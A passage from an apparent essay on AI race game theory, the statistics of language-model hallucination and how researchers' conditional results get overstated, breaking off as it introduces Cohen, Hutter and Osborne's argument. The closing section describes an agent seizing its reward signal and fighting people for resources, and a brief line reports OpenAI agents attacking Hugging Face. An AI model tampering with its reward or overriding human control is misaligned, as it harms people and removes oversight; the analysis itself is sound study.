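At p = 0.1, cutting corners gives a laboratory a higher payoff whatever its rival does (8 against 5 if the rival is careful, 3.5 against −1 if it is not). Both laboratories therefore cut corners and get 3.5 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the advertising game between the two car dealers. Promising to be careful would not help, because each laboratory would gain by breaking the promise even if it were sure the other would keep it. A regulator could solve the problem by penalizing corner-cutting. A penalty above 3 would make mutual caution an equilibrium, and one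 above 4.5 would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did.

At p = 0.4, a laboratory with a careful rival gets 5 by being careful too and 2 by cutting corners, so mutual caution is now an equilibrium without any penalty. Mutual corner-cutting is still an equilibrium, because a laboratory whose rival cuts corners gets −1 by joining in and −4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a stag hunt. Each laboratory wants to be careful but needs some confidence that the other will be. The game changes from one type to the other at p = 0.25, where 10 − 20p equals 5.

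Above that point, a laboratory should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is more than (1 − p)/3p. This threshold is 78 percent at p = 0.3, 50 percent at p = 0.4 and 33 percent at p = 0.5. Inspections alone can be enough here, though in a prisoner's dilemma they would be useless without a penalty.

Nobody knows p, and estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by far more than the gap between 0.1 and 0.4. The laboratories act on their beliefs about p, and one optimistic laboratory is enough to break the agreement. If one laboratory believes p is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.4, the first cuts corners whatever the other does, and the second's best response is to cut corners too.

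The turning point also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If each laboratory loses D in a disaster, the turning point is p = 5/(10 + D), which is 0.25 for D = 10 and 0.05 for D = 90. In the game so far, two careless laboratories are no more dangerous than one. If two were twice as dangerous, a laboratory would do best to be careful above p = 0.25 even if its rival was careless, so it would not need to trust its rival.

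### Information and safety research in later models

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change one assumption in the Armstrong model. There, the highest score always wins. In their version luck also matters, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead is worth. The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

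where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and as m grows without limit the model turns back into the Armstrong model with two teams.

Making progress public now has two effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the second effect can dominate only when the race is highly decisive. In their example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6. At the other end of that example, public information barely changes the risk, which is about 49.5 percent either way under the Armstrong formulas. The advice to keep rivals ignorant thus depends on an assumption that Armstrong and colleagues made for simplicity.

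The historical cases in the paper are suggestive, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model, and they admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure. In one case, the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production in the late 1950s, and American intelligence believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

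In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more favourable view of openness by letting firms respond to each other over time. Their model has two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The two main strategies are racing and "pacing". Under pacing, a leader that gets too far above the threshold pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Of these strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is when the hazard is high.

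The firms in this model are purely selfish and face no regulator, so the model is a counterexample to the claim that competition always forces developers to race. Transparency makes pacing easier to sustain in the model, because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can cheat and build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This is consistent with the Armstrong result, because teams in that model learn about fixed abilities and choose once, whereas firms here can watch and react to each other's behaviour.

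The models also differ on whether safety research helps, as most people would expect it to. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of risky technology races, finds that rivals may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which can reduce or reverse the benefit. The same can happen in the two-laboratory game. Suppose p is 0.4, both laboratories are careful, and researchers then find a way to halve the danger of cutting corners. At p = 0.2, a laboratory that cuts corners alone expects a payoff of 6, compared with 5 for staying careful, so both start cutting corners. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent, and each laboratory's expected payoff falls from 5 to 2. But if both had been cutting corners from the start, the same discovery would have raised each one's expected payoff from −1 to 2.

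In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research can encourage either racing or pacing. It favours racing when it lowers the hazard, because recklessness becomes less dangerous, and pacing when it makes the safety threshold rise faster, because a careful firm has a shorter wait. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as quickly as a firm racing at full speed.

### Three policies from the same theory

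People who write about AI policy use this theory to recommend racing, threatening and agreeing. They mostly differ about the payoffs.

The case for racing treats the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which the other side will race whatever happens. President Trump has made a version of this argument without using game theory terms. Asked about a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Two weeks later he ruled out cooperating with China because the United States was "leading by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. Racing is the rational choice if a rival's victory is intolerable and the danger from the technology is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sets out this view to criticise it,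 notes that only the order of the payoffs in its table is meaningful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work, and that an American project to build superintelligence first would provoke China to stop it. In a race model, the threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff from racing. In the two-laboratory game at p = 0.1, a lone racer expects 8. If its rival would destroy the project with a probability of more than 37.5 percent, leaving the racer with nothing, the racer would expect less than 5 and should hold back.

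That calculation leaves out the harm done if a sabotage campaign turns into a war. The argument also relies on two claims that are in tension. One is that treaties are ineffective because nobody can verify them, and the other is that rivals will easily spot a superintelligence project by satellite. Monitoring good enough to justify an attack should also be good enough to verify compliance with at least some agreements about large projects.

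*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recommends that states agree not to race to build superintelligence. It accepts the racers' main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care above all about survival, but argues that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. Rivals would have a reason to attack before the technology was finished, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and whoever ran it could overthrow their own government. Both states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

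In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to list the second player's payoff first in those two cells. If the first player's payoff came first, the game would not be a trust dilemma.) A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. This follows from their payoffs, but they chose those payoffs to illustrate the point, and in the two-laboratory game the corresponding threshold is 50 percent when p = 0.4.

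They also write that both countries would prefer restraint if the dangers were merely "non-negligible". This is true of states that want only to be safe, because winning gives them nothing that mutual restraint doesn't, but not of a state that values being ahead for its own sake. The two-laboratory game is still a prisoner's dilemma at a non-negligible risk of 10 percent (p = 0.1), because the winner gets twice what a careful laboratory expects. Trump's remarks about keeping the American lead suggest that at least one important player values being ahead for its own sake.

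Both texts mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who according to *Superintelligence Strategy* would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses concern that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10 percent. In the two-laboratory game, a limit of 10 percent corresponds to a disaster four times as bad as the prize is good. Compton's limit corresponds to one about 170,000 times as bad, and game theory cannot show which valuation is right.

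### Pauses and agreements in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone might be safer if they all slowed down together, but any company that slowed alone risked losing.

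That description fits a trust dilemma equally well. In both games, slowing down alone is a mistake. They differ in whether a laboratory would slow down if it knew that all the others had, which Axios doesn't mention. The signatories' request for an international framework is at least consistent with wanting to slow down if others do. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a binding rule on everyone, so the signatures alone are not enough to tell which game the companies are in.

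In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators are meant to make companies' promises verifiable, which is necessary to resolve a trust dilemma. The second step may need legal help because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult.

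Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help in a trust dilemma if the audits let each company see that the others are keeping their word.

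Prospects for an agreement between governments looked poor. Trump continued to reject joint safety work with China (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing talks with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also describes a "race to the top", in which job candidates, customers and journalists sometimes reward a company for being careful and its rivals then copy it. Most race models omit this force. In the two-laboratory game at p = 0.1, a reward for caution worth more than 3 would have the same effect as the penalty.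 Amodei's evidence is what he has seen while recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible and researchers could measure it.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Critics object that describing AI development as a race helps make it one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the two countries are locked into a struggle because of a story in which whoever first reaches human-level AI wins everything. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when a country races, it makes its opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers readers to an essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that calls the race "the most dangerous fiction".

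The usual reply is that changing the vocabulary won't remove the incentives, because companies will still want customers and governments will still want military power.

Which side is right depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the reply is correct, because a laboratory cuts safety whatever it believes about its rival. In a trust dilemma, the outcome depends on what the laboratories believe about each other. At p = 0.4, a laboratory should be careful if it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be careful, but not if speeches have lowered that estimate to 40 percent. Its rival will then see it cutting safety and do the same, so the speeches will appear to have been accurate.

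Two historical cases partly support the critics. False beliefs about the other side drove the missile race of the late 1950s and, in part, the first race for an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The rivalry itself was real in both cases, however.

### What evidence would select among the models

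It would be most useful to know how laboratories respond when a rival slows down. If they sped up, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, and if they slowed down too, that would suggest a trust dilemma. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI's response after its own agents attacked Hugging Face are small tests of this kind. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. One pause shows that competition does not make pausing impossible, but it shows little about how long a company would pause or whether it would do so before an accident.

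Release records could help distinguish between the other models. In the Armstrong model with public information, the leader takes the greatest risks when a rival is close behind. If that is right, the records should show companies spending less time on testing when a competitor has just caught up. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and found that falling behind drove them to choose unsafe development. This is some evidence against the hope that laggards will give up and play safe. Unlike the risks in most fears about AI, however, the risk in this game falls only on the player who takes it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models play the same game with more extreme strategies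 than people do, so researchers cannot simply use them in place of human players.

Researchers would also need to know how decisive a lead is. If competitors can copy a breakthrough within months, finishing first is worth less than most of these models assume, and developers gain less by cutting safety to do it.

Finally, evidence that a developer is careless does not show that competition made it so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to hurry into three parts: impatience, bearing only some of the harm from a disaster, and the contest for the prize. A company with no rivals would still face the first two. To find out how much competition adds, researchers would have to compare how the same company treats safety in products with close rivals and in products with none.

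## The statistics of hallucination and the headline that it is inevitable

AI developers compete on public leaderboards, and most of the tests behind them reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes some hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, to this scoring. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

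The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, language models must make such errors at some minimum rate. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and within two weeks a publication ran a headline claiming that OpenAI had admitted hallucinations were "mathematically inevitable", although OpenAI had already published a denial that they were inevitable.

### From writing to judging

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to be more helpful and accurate. The theorem concerns base models and assumes that everything in the training text is true.

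A language model can avoid false statements entirely by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating only true sentences from its training text. But a model that did either would match the training text as a whole poorly, and pretraining optimizes models to match it closely.

To find out how many errors a good imitation must contain, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any base model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The error rate in writing then satisfies

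err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_judge is the share of statements that the model misjudges, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. To calculate δ, take all the statements that the model accepts and compare the total probability it gives them with their actual share of the text.

The proof shows that errors in judging statements imply errors in generating them. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as they have in the text, so the probability missing from the true ones must go to false ones among them.

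Suppose the training text contains nothing about the birthdays of a group of people, and the model has to name a date for each. The best it can do is give all 365 dates the same probability. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so every date's probability falls just below the cut-off. The model therefore rejects all the dates, true and false, and is wrong about half of the statements. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 percent.

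Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its training score. They also point to OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text mentions it many times. Many other people's birthdays appear only once or not at all. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample. For example, if 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has about a 20 percent chance of being a new species.

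The singleton rate applies the same idea to training text. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday mentions in the text concern people whose birthday appears exactly once. Then about 20 percent of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated base model can only guess at those, so it should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, which are used only to estimate the share of questions whose answers are missing from the text.

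The word "about" covers a correction for sample size. For a calibrated model and N training examples, the theorem guarantees, with 99 percent probability, an error rate of at least

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

With a singleton rate of 20 percent, the lower bound on the error rate is 18 percent for 100 million examples and under 8 percent for one million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate at most slightly above 20 percent.

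The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, when questions about them are as frequent as in the training text. Someone who asks only about celebrities will see fewer errors, and a genealogist will probably see more. Other errors have different causes, such as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. A better model can remove that kind of error, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was not in the training text.

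The model must also answer as often as its training text does. Suppose it gives every birthday it has seen and says "I don't know" for the other 20 percent. It never errs, which is consistent with the theorem because δ is now 20 percent and cancels the singleton rate. The model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it says "I don't know" where the text would have given a date. In the ordinary sense, a speaker is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, and such a speaker would also say she didn't know. Much of the confusion about the paper comes from the difference between these two senses of calibration.

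### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach models to abstain more often. To explain why hallucinations persist anyway, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, abstaining always earns 0, while an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365.

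They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. A model that is 30 percent sure would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. One that is 80 percent sure would average 0.2 points, so it should answer.

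OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show those results with penalties of 1 and 3 points.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
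| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, so an accuracy score can hide a large difference in honesty. The comparison does not show that such scores made o4-mini guess, and even according to the post, evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". For the argument to hold, developers must also train their models to do well on these tests. That is plausible, but the paper supports it with an analysis of incentives, not an experiment.

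### "OpenAI admits"

OpenAI's post lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception and replies, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", the paper gives the example of a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise says "I don't know".

Thirteen days after the post, Computerworld published *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws* (2025). FlowingData quotes a passage from it that lists three factors that "made hallucinations inevitable": facts that are rare in the training data, the limits of current models, and problems that no computer can feasibly solve. The paper does discuss all three, but as sources of error in base models. Its example of a limited model is the one that miscounted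 the Ds, and its example of an infeasible problem is decrypting a message, for which the paper accepts "I don't know" as a valid answer.

heise online's *OpenAI Paper* went further and reported that the post itself "states that hallucinations cannot be avoided". As evidence it quoted a passage on why spelling errors disappear with scale while errors about arbitrary facts do not. That passage is about pretraining, and it goes on to say that later stages should ideally remove these errors.

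The same post and one of the paper's authors, Santosh Vempala, also contributed to the confusion. The post says that "some errors are inevitable" when it explains pretraining, and that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer. The summary of Vempala's 2025 talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025), limited the claim to pretrained models, but he dropped that condition in November 2026. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, which announces the study's publication in *Nature*, quotes him as saying, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset."

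OpenAI is right that hallucinations are not inevitable, but the database example proves only that a system can avoid them. It does not show that a useful general chatbot will, and every chatbot on the market could continue to hallucinate without contradicting it. A model that answers whenever it is more than 90 percent sure will still be wrong some of the time, and one that waits for certainty will rarely answer. The model also has to judge its own confidence accurately.

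People still repeat the headline. A library guide from Illinois Tech cites both the paper and the Computerworld article and tells students, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable". Its advice to check facts is sound whether or not hallucinations are inevitable. Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, described a 2025 proof that hallucinations are unavoidable "under current LLM architectures". If this refers to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, the condition is also wrong, because their analysis does not depend on the architecture.

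### A different "inevitable"

An earlier paper does claim that all language models must hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any failure to reproduce the output of a "ground truth function", which assigns one correct answer to every possible question. Their proof resembles the one for the halting problem:

1. List all the models in some set, including every stage of their training, and list all possible questions.
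2. Let the correct answer to the first question be something other than what the first model answers, let the correct answer to the second question differ from the second model's answer, and so on.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

A small change makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. If the correct answer to the nth question differs from the answers the first n models give, the tenth model is wrong about the tenth question and every later one.

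The proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' outputs. It therefore establishes that every model fails to match some possible set of correct answers, but not that any model fails to match the correct answers to the questions people ask. Xu and colleagues move from the first claim to the second by saying that their formal world "is a part of the real world". They do give some real problems that current models would fail, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are over a trillion strings, and few users would call a model's failure to finish that list a hallucination.

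| | Kalai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a hallucination | A plausible false statement | Any mismatch with the one correct answer |
| Which models must hallucinate | Calibrated base models | All computable models |
| Why | The training text lacks some facts that follow no pattern | For any model, one can define a truth that it gets wrong |
| How often | At least about the singleton rate, for facts of this kind | The theorem gives no rate |

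The two results differ less clearly on abstention than they might, because Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about it. Their definition counts "I don't know" as a mismatch and so a hallucination, but they later remark that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem does not apply to models that get information from search engines or databases, as many chatbots now do. Neither exception appears in the abstract, which calls hallucination inevitable for "real world LLMs".

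Later writers dropped more of the conditions or merged the two arguments. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the theorem as an innate limitation "rooted in the very nature of computability". An article from the business school IMD describes hallucination as the OpenAI paper does and then calls it "a Gödelian inevitability", although that paper's bound has nothing to do with Gödel. The article does make an exception for a system that says "I don't know".

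### What the critics found

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept Xu and colleagues' theorem and prove a slightly stronger version. But they object that an infinite set of questions can still be extremely unlikely to come up. Suppose someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable method can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are.

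That refutes the inference from "infinitely many errors" to "a practical problem". It is little reassurance about actual models, because the method in the proof memorises the answers to all short questions. There are more than 10^28 strings of 20 letters and spaces, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the method can need a huge amount of data. They also show that hardly any method could work with less data unless it exploited some structure in language. Their result is consistent with the singleton rate, which falls towards zero as every fact comes to appear repeatedly in the training text.

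The statistical argument has critics too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the bound and noted that any model that gives every string some probability will hallucinate occasionally, so the rate is what matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound on that rate becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, and that removing this limitation requires an extra assumption about probabilities. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that each correct answer is an independent random draw. That is nearly true of birthdays but not of most facts. For example, a historian's dissertation is probably about history, so a model can guess its subject better than chance.

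Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

### Abstention in the models of 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones, and does not penalize abstaining. Scores range from −100 to 100. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By about September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 44.

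The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, as arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains. It is easy to misread as the share of all questions answered wrongly. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86 percent in June, but it also had the highest accuracy that spring, at 57 percent according to Artificial Analysis. These figures imply that it answered about 37 percent of all the questions wrongly and abstained on only 6 percent.

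By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had brought the rate down to about 4 percent. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that it answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3 percent of all the questions and may have abstained on as many as half. The questions are hard, so neither the 4.2 nor the 2.3 percent figure estimates how often the model misleads people in everyday use.

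A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in the September results, at 1 percent. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that it may be easier for a small model to know its limits. Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79 percent. Part of the change since spring may be due to the company replacing some of the test questions.

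Scoring has also begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommended. In its main index of model capabilities, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent. Blind guessing still lowers a model's score. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Answering one more would add 0.01 points to its index score if right and subtract 0.01 if wrong, so it should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure. For its separate Decision Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline to answer. The original exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know".

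The newest results are good evidence that capable models can abstain far more often than GPT-5.5 did. They don't show whether scoring was the reason, because developers changed their models and training data over the same months. Training two copies of the same model, but penalizing wrong answers in only one, would test that explanation directly.

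## How conditional results become universal claims

OpenAI limited its claim about unavoidable hallucinations to base models, but journalists repeated it without that limit. The results of the other six models also reached the public without some of their conditions, though the missing conditions and the people who dropped them varied.

| Model | Condition that disappeared | Change in wording | Who made the change | Effect |
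|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbots | The user starts undecided and never suspects flattery | "Can" became "will", and a simulation became a "proof" | Newsletters, news sites and social media, helped by the paper's title | Alarm |
| Containment | One checker must be right about every program | "No checker works for all programs" became "no superintelligence can be contained" | The authors' abstract, a press office and journalists | Alarm |
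| Power-seeking | The agent is optimal, and every way of assigning its rewards counts equally | Readers took "most" and "power" in their everyday senses | One author's early post, which he later corrected, and a speaker on AI risk | Alarm |
| Off switch | The human never makes a mistake | "Beneficial in this game" became "provably beneficial" | One of the authors, in talks | Reassurance |
| Incomplete objective | Goods compete for resources, and running out of one is ruinous | "Under these conditions" became "reliably" | The authors, in a caption | Alarm |
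| Races | Skill, enmity and the danger of cutting corners have particular values | "For some values" became "always" | Politicians, policy writers and journalists | Alarm, and support for racing |
| Hallucination | A base model answers as often as its training text does | "Base models" became "language models" | Journalists, and later one of the authors | Alarm |

In all seven cases, at least one of the researchers, not just journalists, published a statement broader than the result. The race paper's result, for example, concerned what rivals know about each other, not competition in general. Most of these statements appeared where there was little room for conditions, such as titles, abstracts, slides, a caption and a quotation for a university's announcement. The papers usually state the conditions correctly, but several pages in.

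A reader who compares a headline with an abstract will notice that "can" has become "will". A change in the order of "every" and "some" is harder to notice. "Every checker fails on some program" sounds much like "some program defeats every checker", but only the second means that a single program defeats them all. Changes in the meaning of technical terms are the hardest to notice, because the wording can stay the same. A reporter could copy the title "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" exactly and still mislead anyone who doesn't know how the paper defines "power".

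Six of the seven results caused alarm. This is weak evidence that people inflate alarming results more often than reassuring ones, because alarming results are more likely to become famous.

### Pfleiderer's chameleons

In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) describes a more evasive way of dropping conditions. He calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have little to do with the real economy but people apply its conclusions there without enough criticism.

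Pfleiderer begins with "bookshelf" models, which only work out what follows from a set of assumptions. These do no harm in themselves, but before using one to guide policy, people should compare its assumptions with what they know about the world. In a passage that Foss (2014) quotes at length in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, Pfleiderer explains how a model can escape this check. An economist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Others shorten this to "Q shows that X", and some readers start to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders in effect treat X as "innocent until proven guilty", replying that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that only data can settle the matter and nobody has yet refuted X.

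Suppose a model shows that, if banks never fail, they should borrow nearly all the money they lend. A lobbyist cites the model to oppose a limit on bank borrowing. When a regulator objects that banks do fail, the lobbyist answers that it is only a model and that every model simplifies, but cites it to another regulator the following week.

In *Chameleon models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil agreed that the problem is how people use models, and added that assumptions matter more when the stakes are higher. One of her readers thought this was too lenient, and argued that people who tolerate bad models because they seem harmless will not recognise a good one when they need it.

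Of the seven cases, the race models fit Pfleiderer's description best. Policy writers use payoff tables with invented numbers to advise governments, as *The Manhattan Trap* does when it advises them on verification. If someone questions the numbers, a defender can call them illustrative, even though the advice depends on them.

The off-switch game only partly fits this pattern. Russell's slides called the robot "provably beneficial", and a defender answered critics by saying that its authors had never believed the problem was solved. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed the model's main limits in the original paper, so the modest reading predates the criticism.

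The other cases are mostly plain overstatement, without the retreat. Turner changed his wording in response to criticism of the power-seeking theorems, which defenders of a chameleon model would not do. Alfonseca stood by the strong claim about containment when a reporter questioned it. The caption in the incomplete-objective paper is too broad. OpenAI rejected the strong claim about hallucination before the headlines appeared, and the people who announced a mathematical proof about chatbots had not built the model.

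The same pattern can arise without anyone being evasive, if different people make the bold claim and the modest one. Advocates spread the bold claim. When critics object to it, the researchers correctly defend the modest one, and onlookers conclude that the objection has been answered. This could easily happen with the chatbot paper, since its authors can defend everything in the simulations without defending the claim that ChatGPT drives rational people mad.

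Accepting a model's conclusion until someone disproves it is a poor rule for economic theory, but it has some justification for warnings about catastrophe, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Even a 2 percent chance of disaster can be worth preparing for when the stakes are high, but the high stakes don't make the disaster any more likely.

### From six assumptions to "AI will eliminate humanity"

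An episode from 2022 shows how a claim changes at each step between a paper and the public. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning one that learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives, may come to seize control of its own reward signal.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" uses a magic box as its main illustration. The box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world, but its experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in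 front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the hypothesis about the box and acts only to maximize the number the camera sees. More energy would always help it protect the camera against accidents and interfering people. If it is capable enough to win the resulting competition with people for energy, they have none left to grow food.

The argument depends on six numbered assumptions, which in plain words are:

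1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
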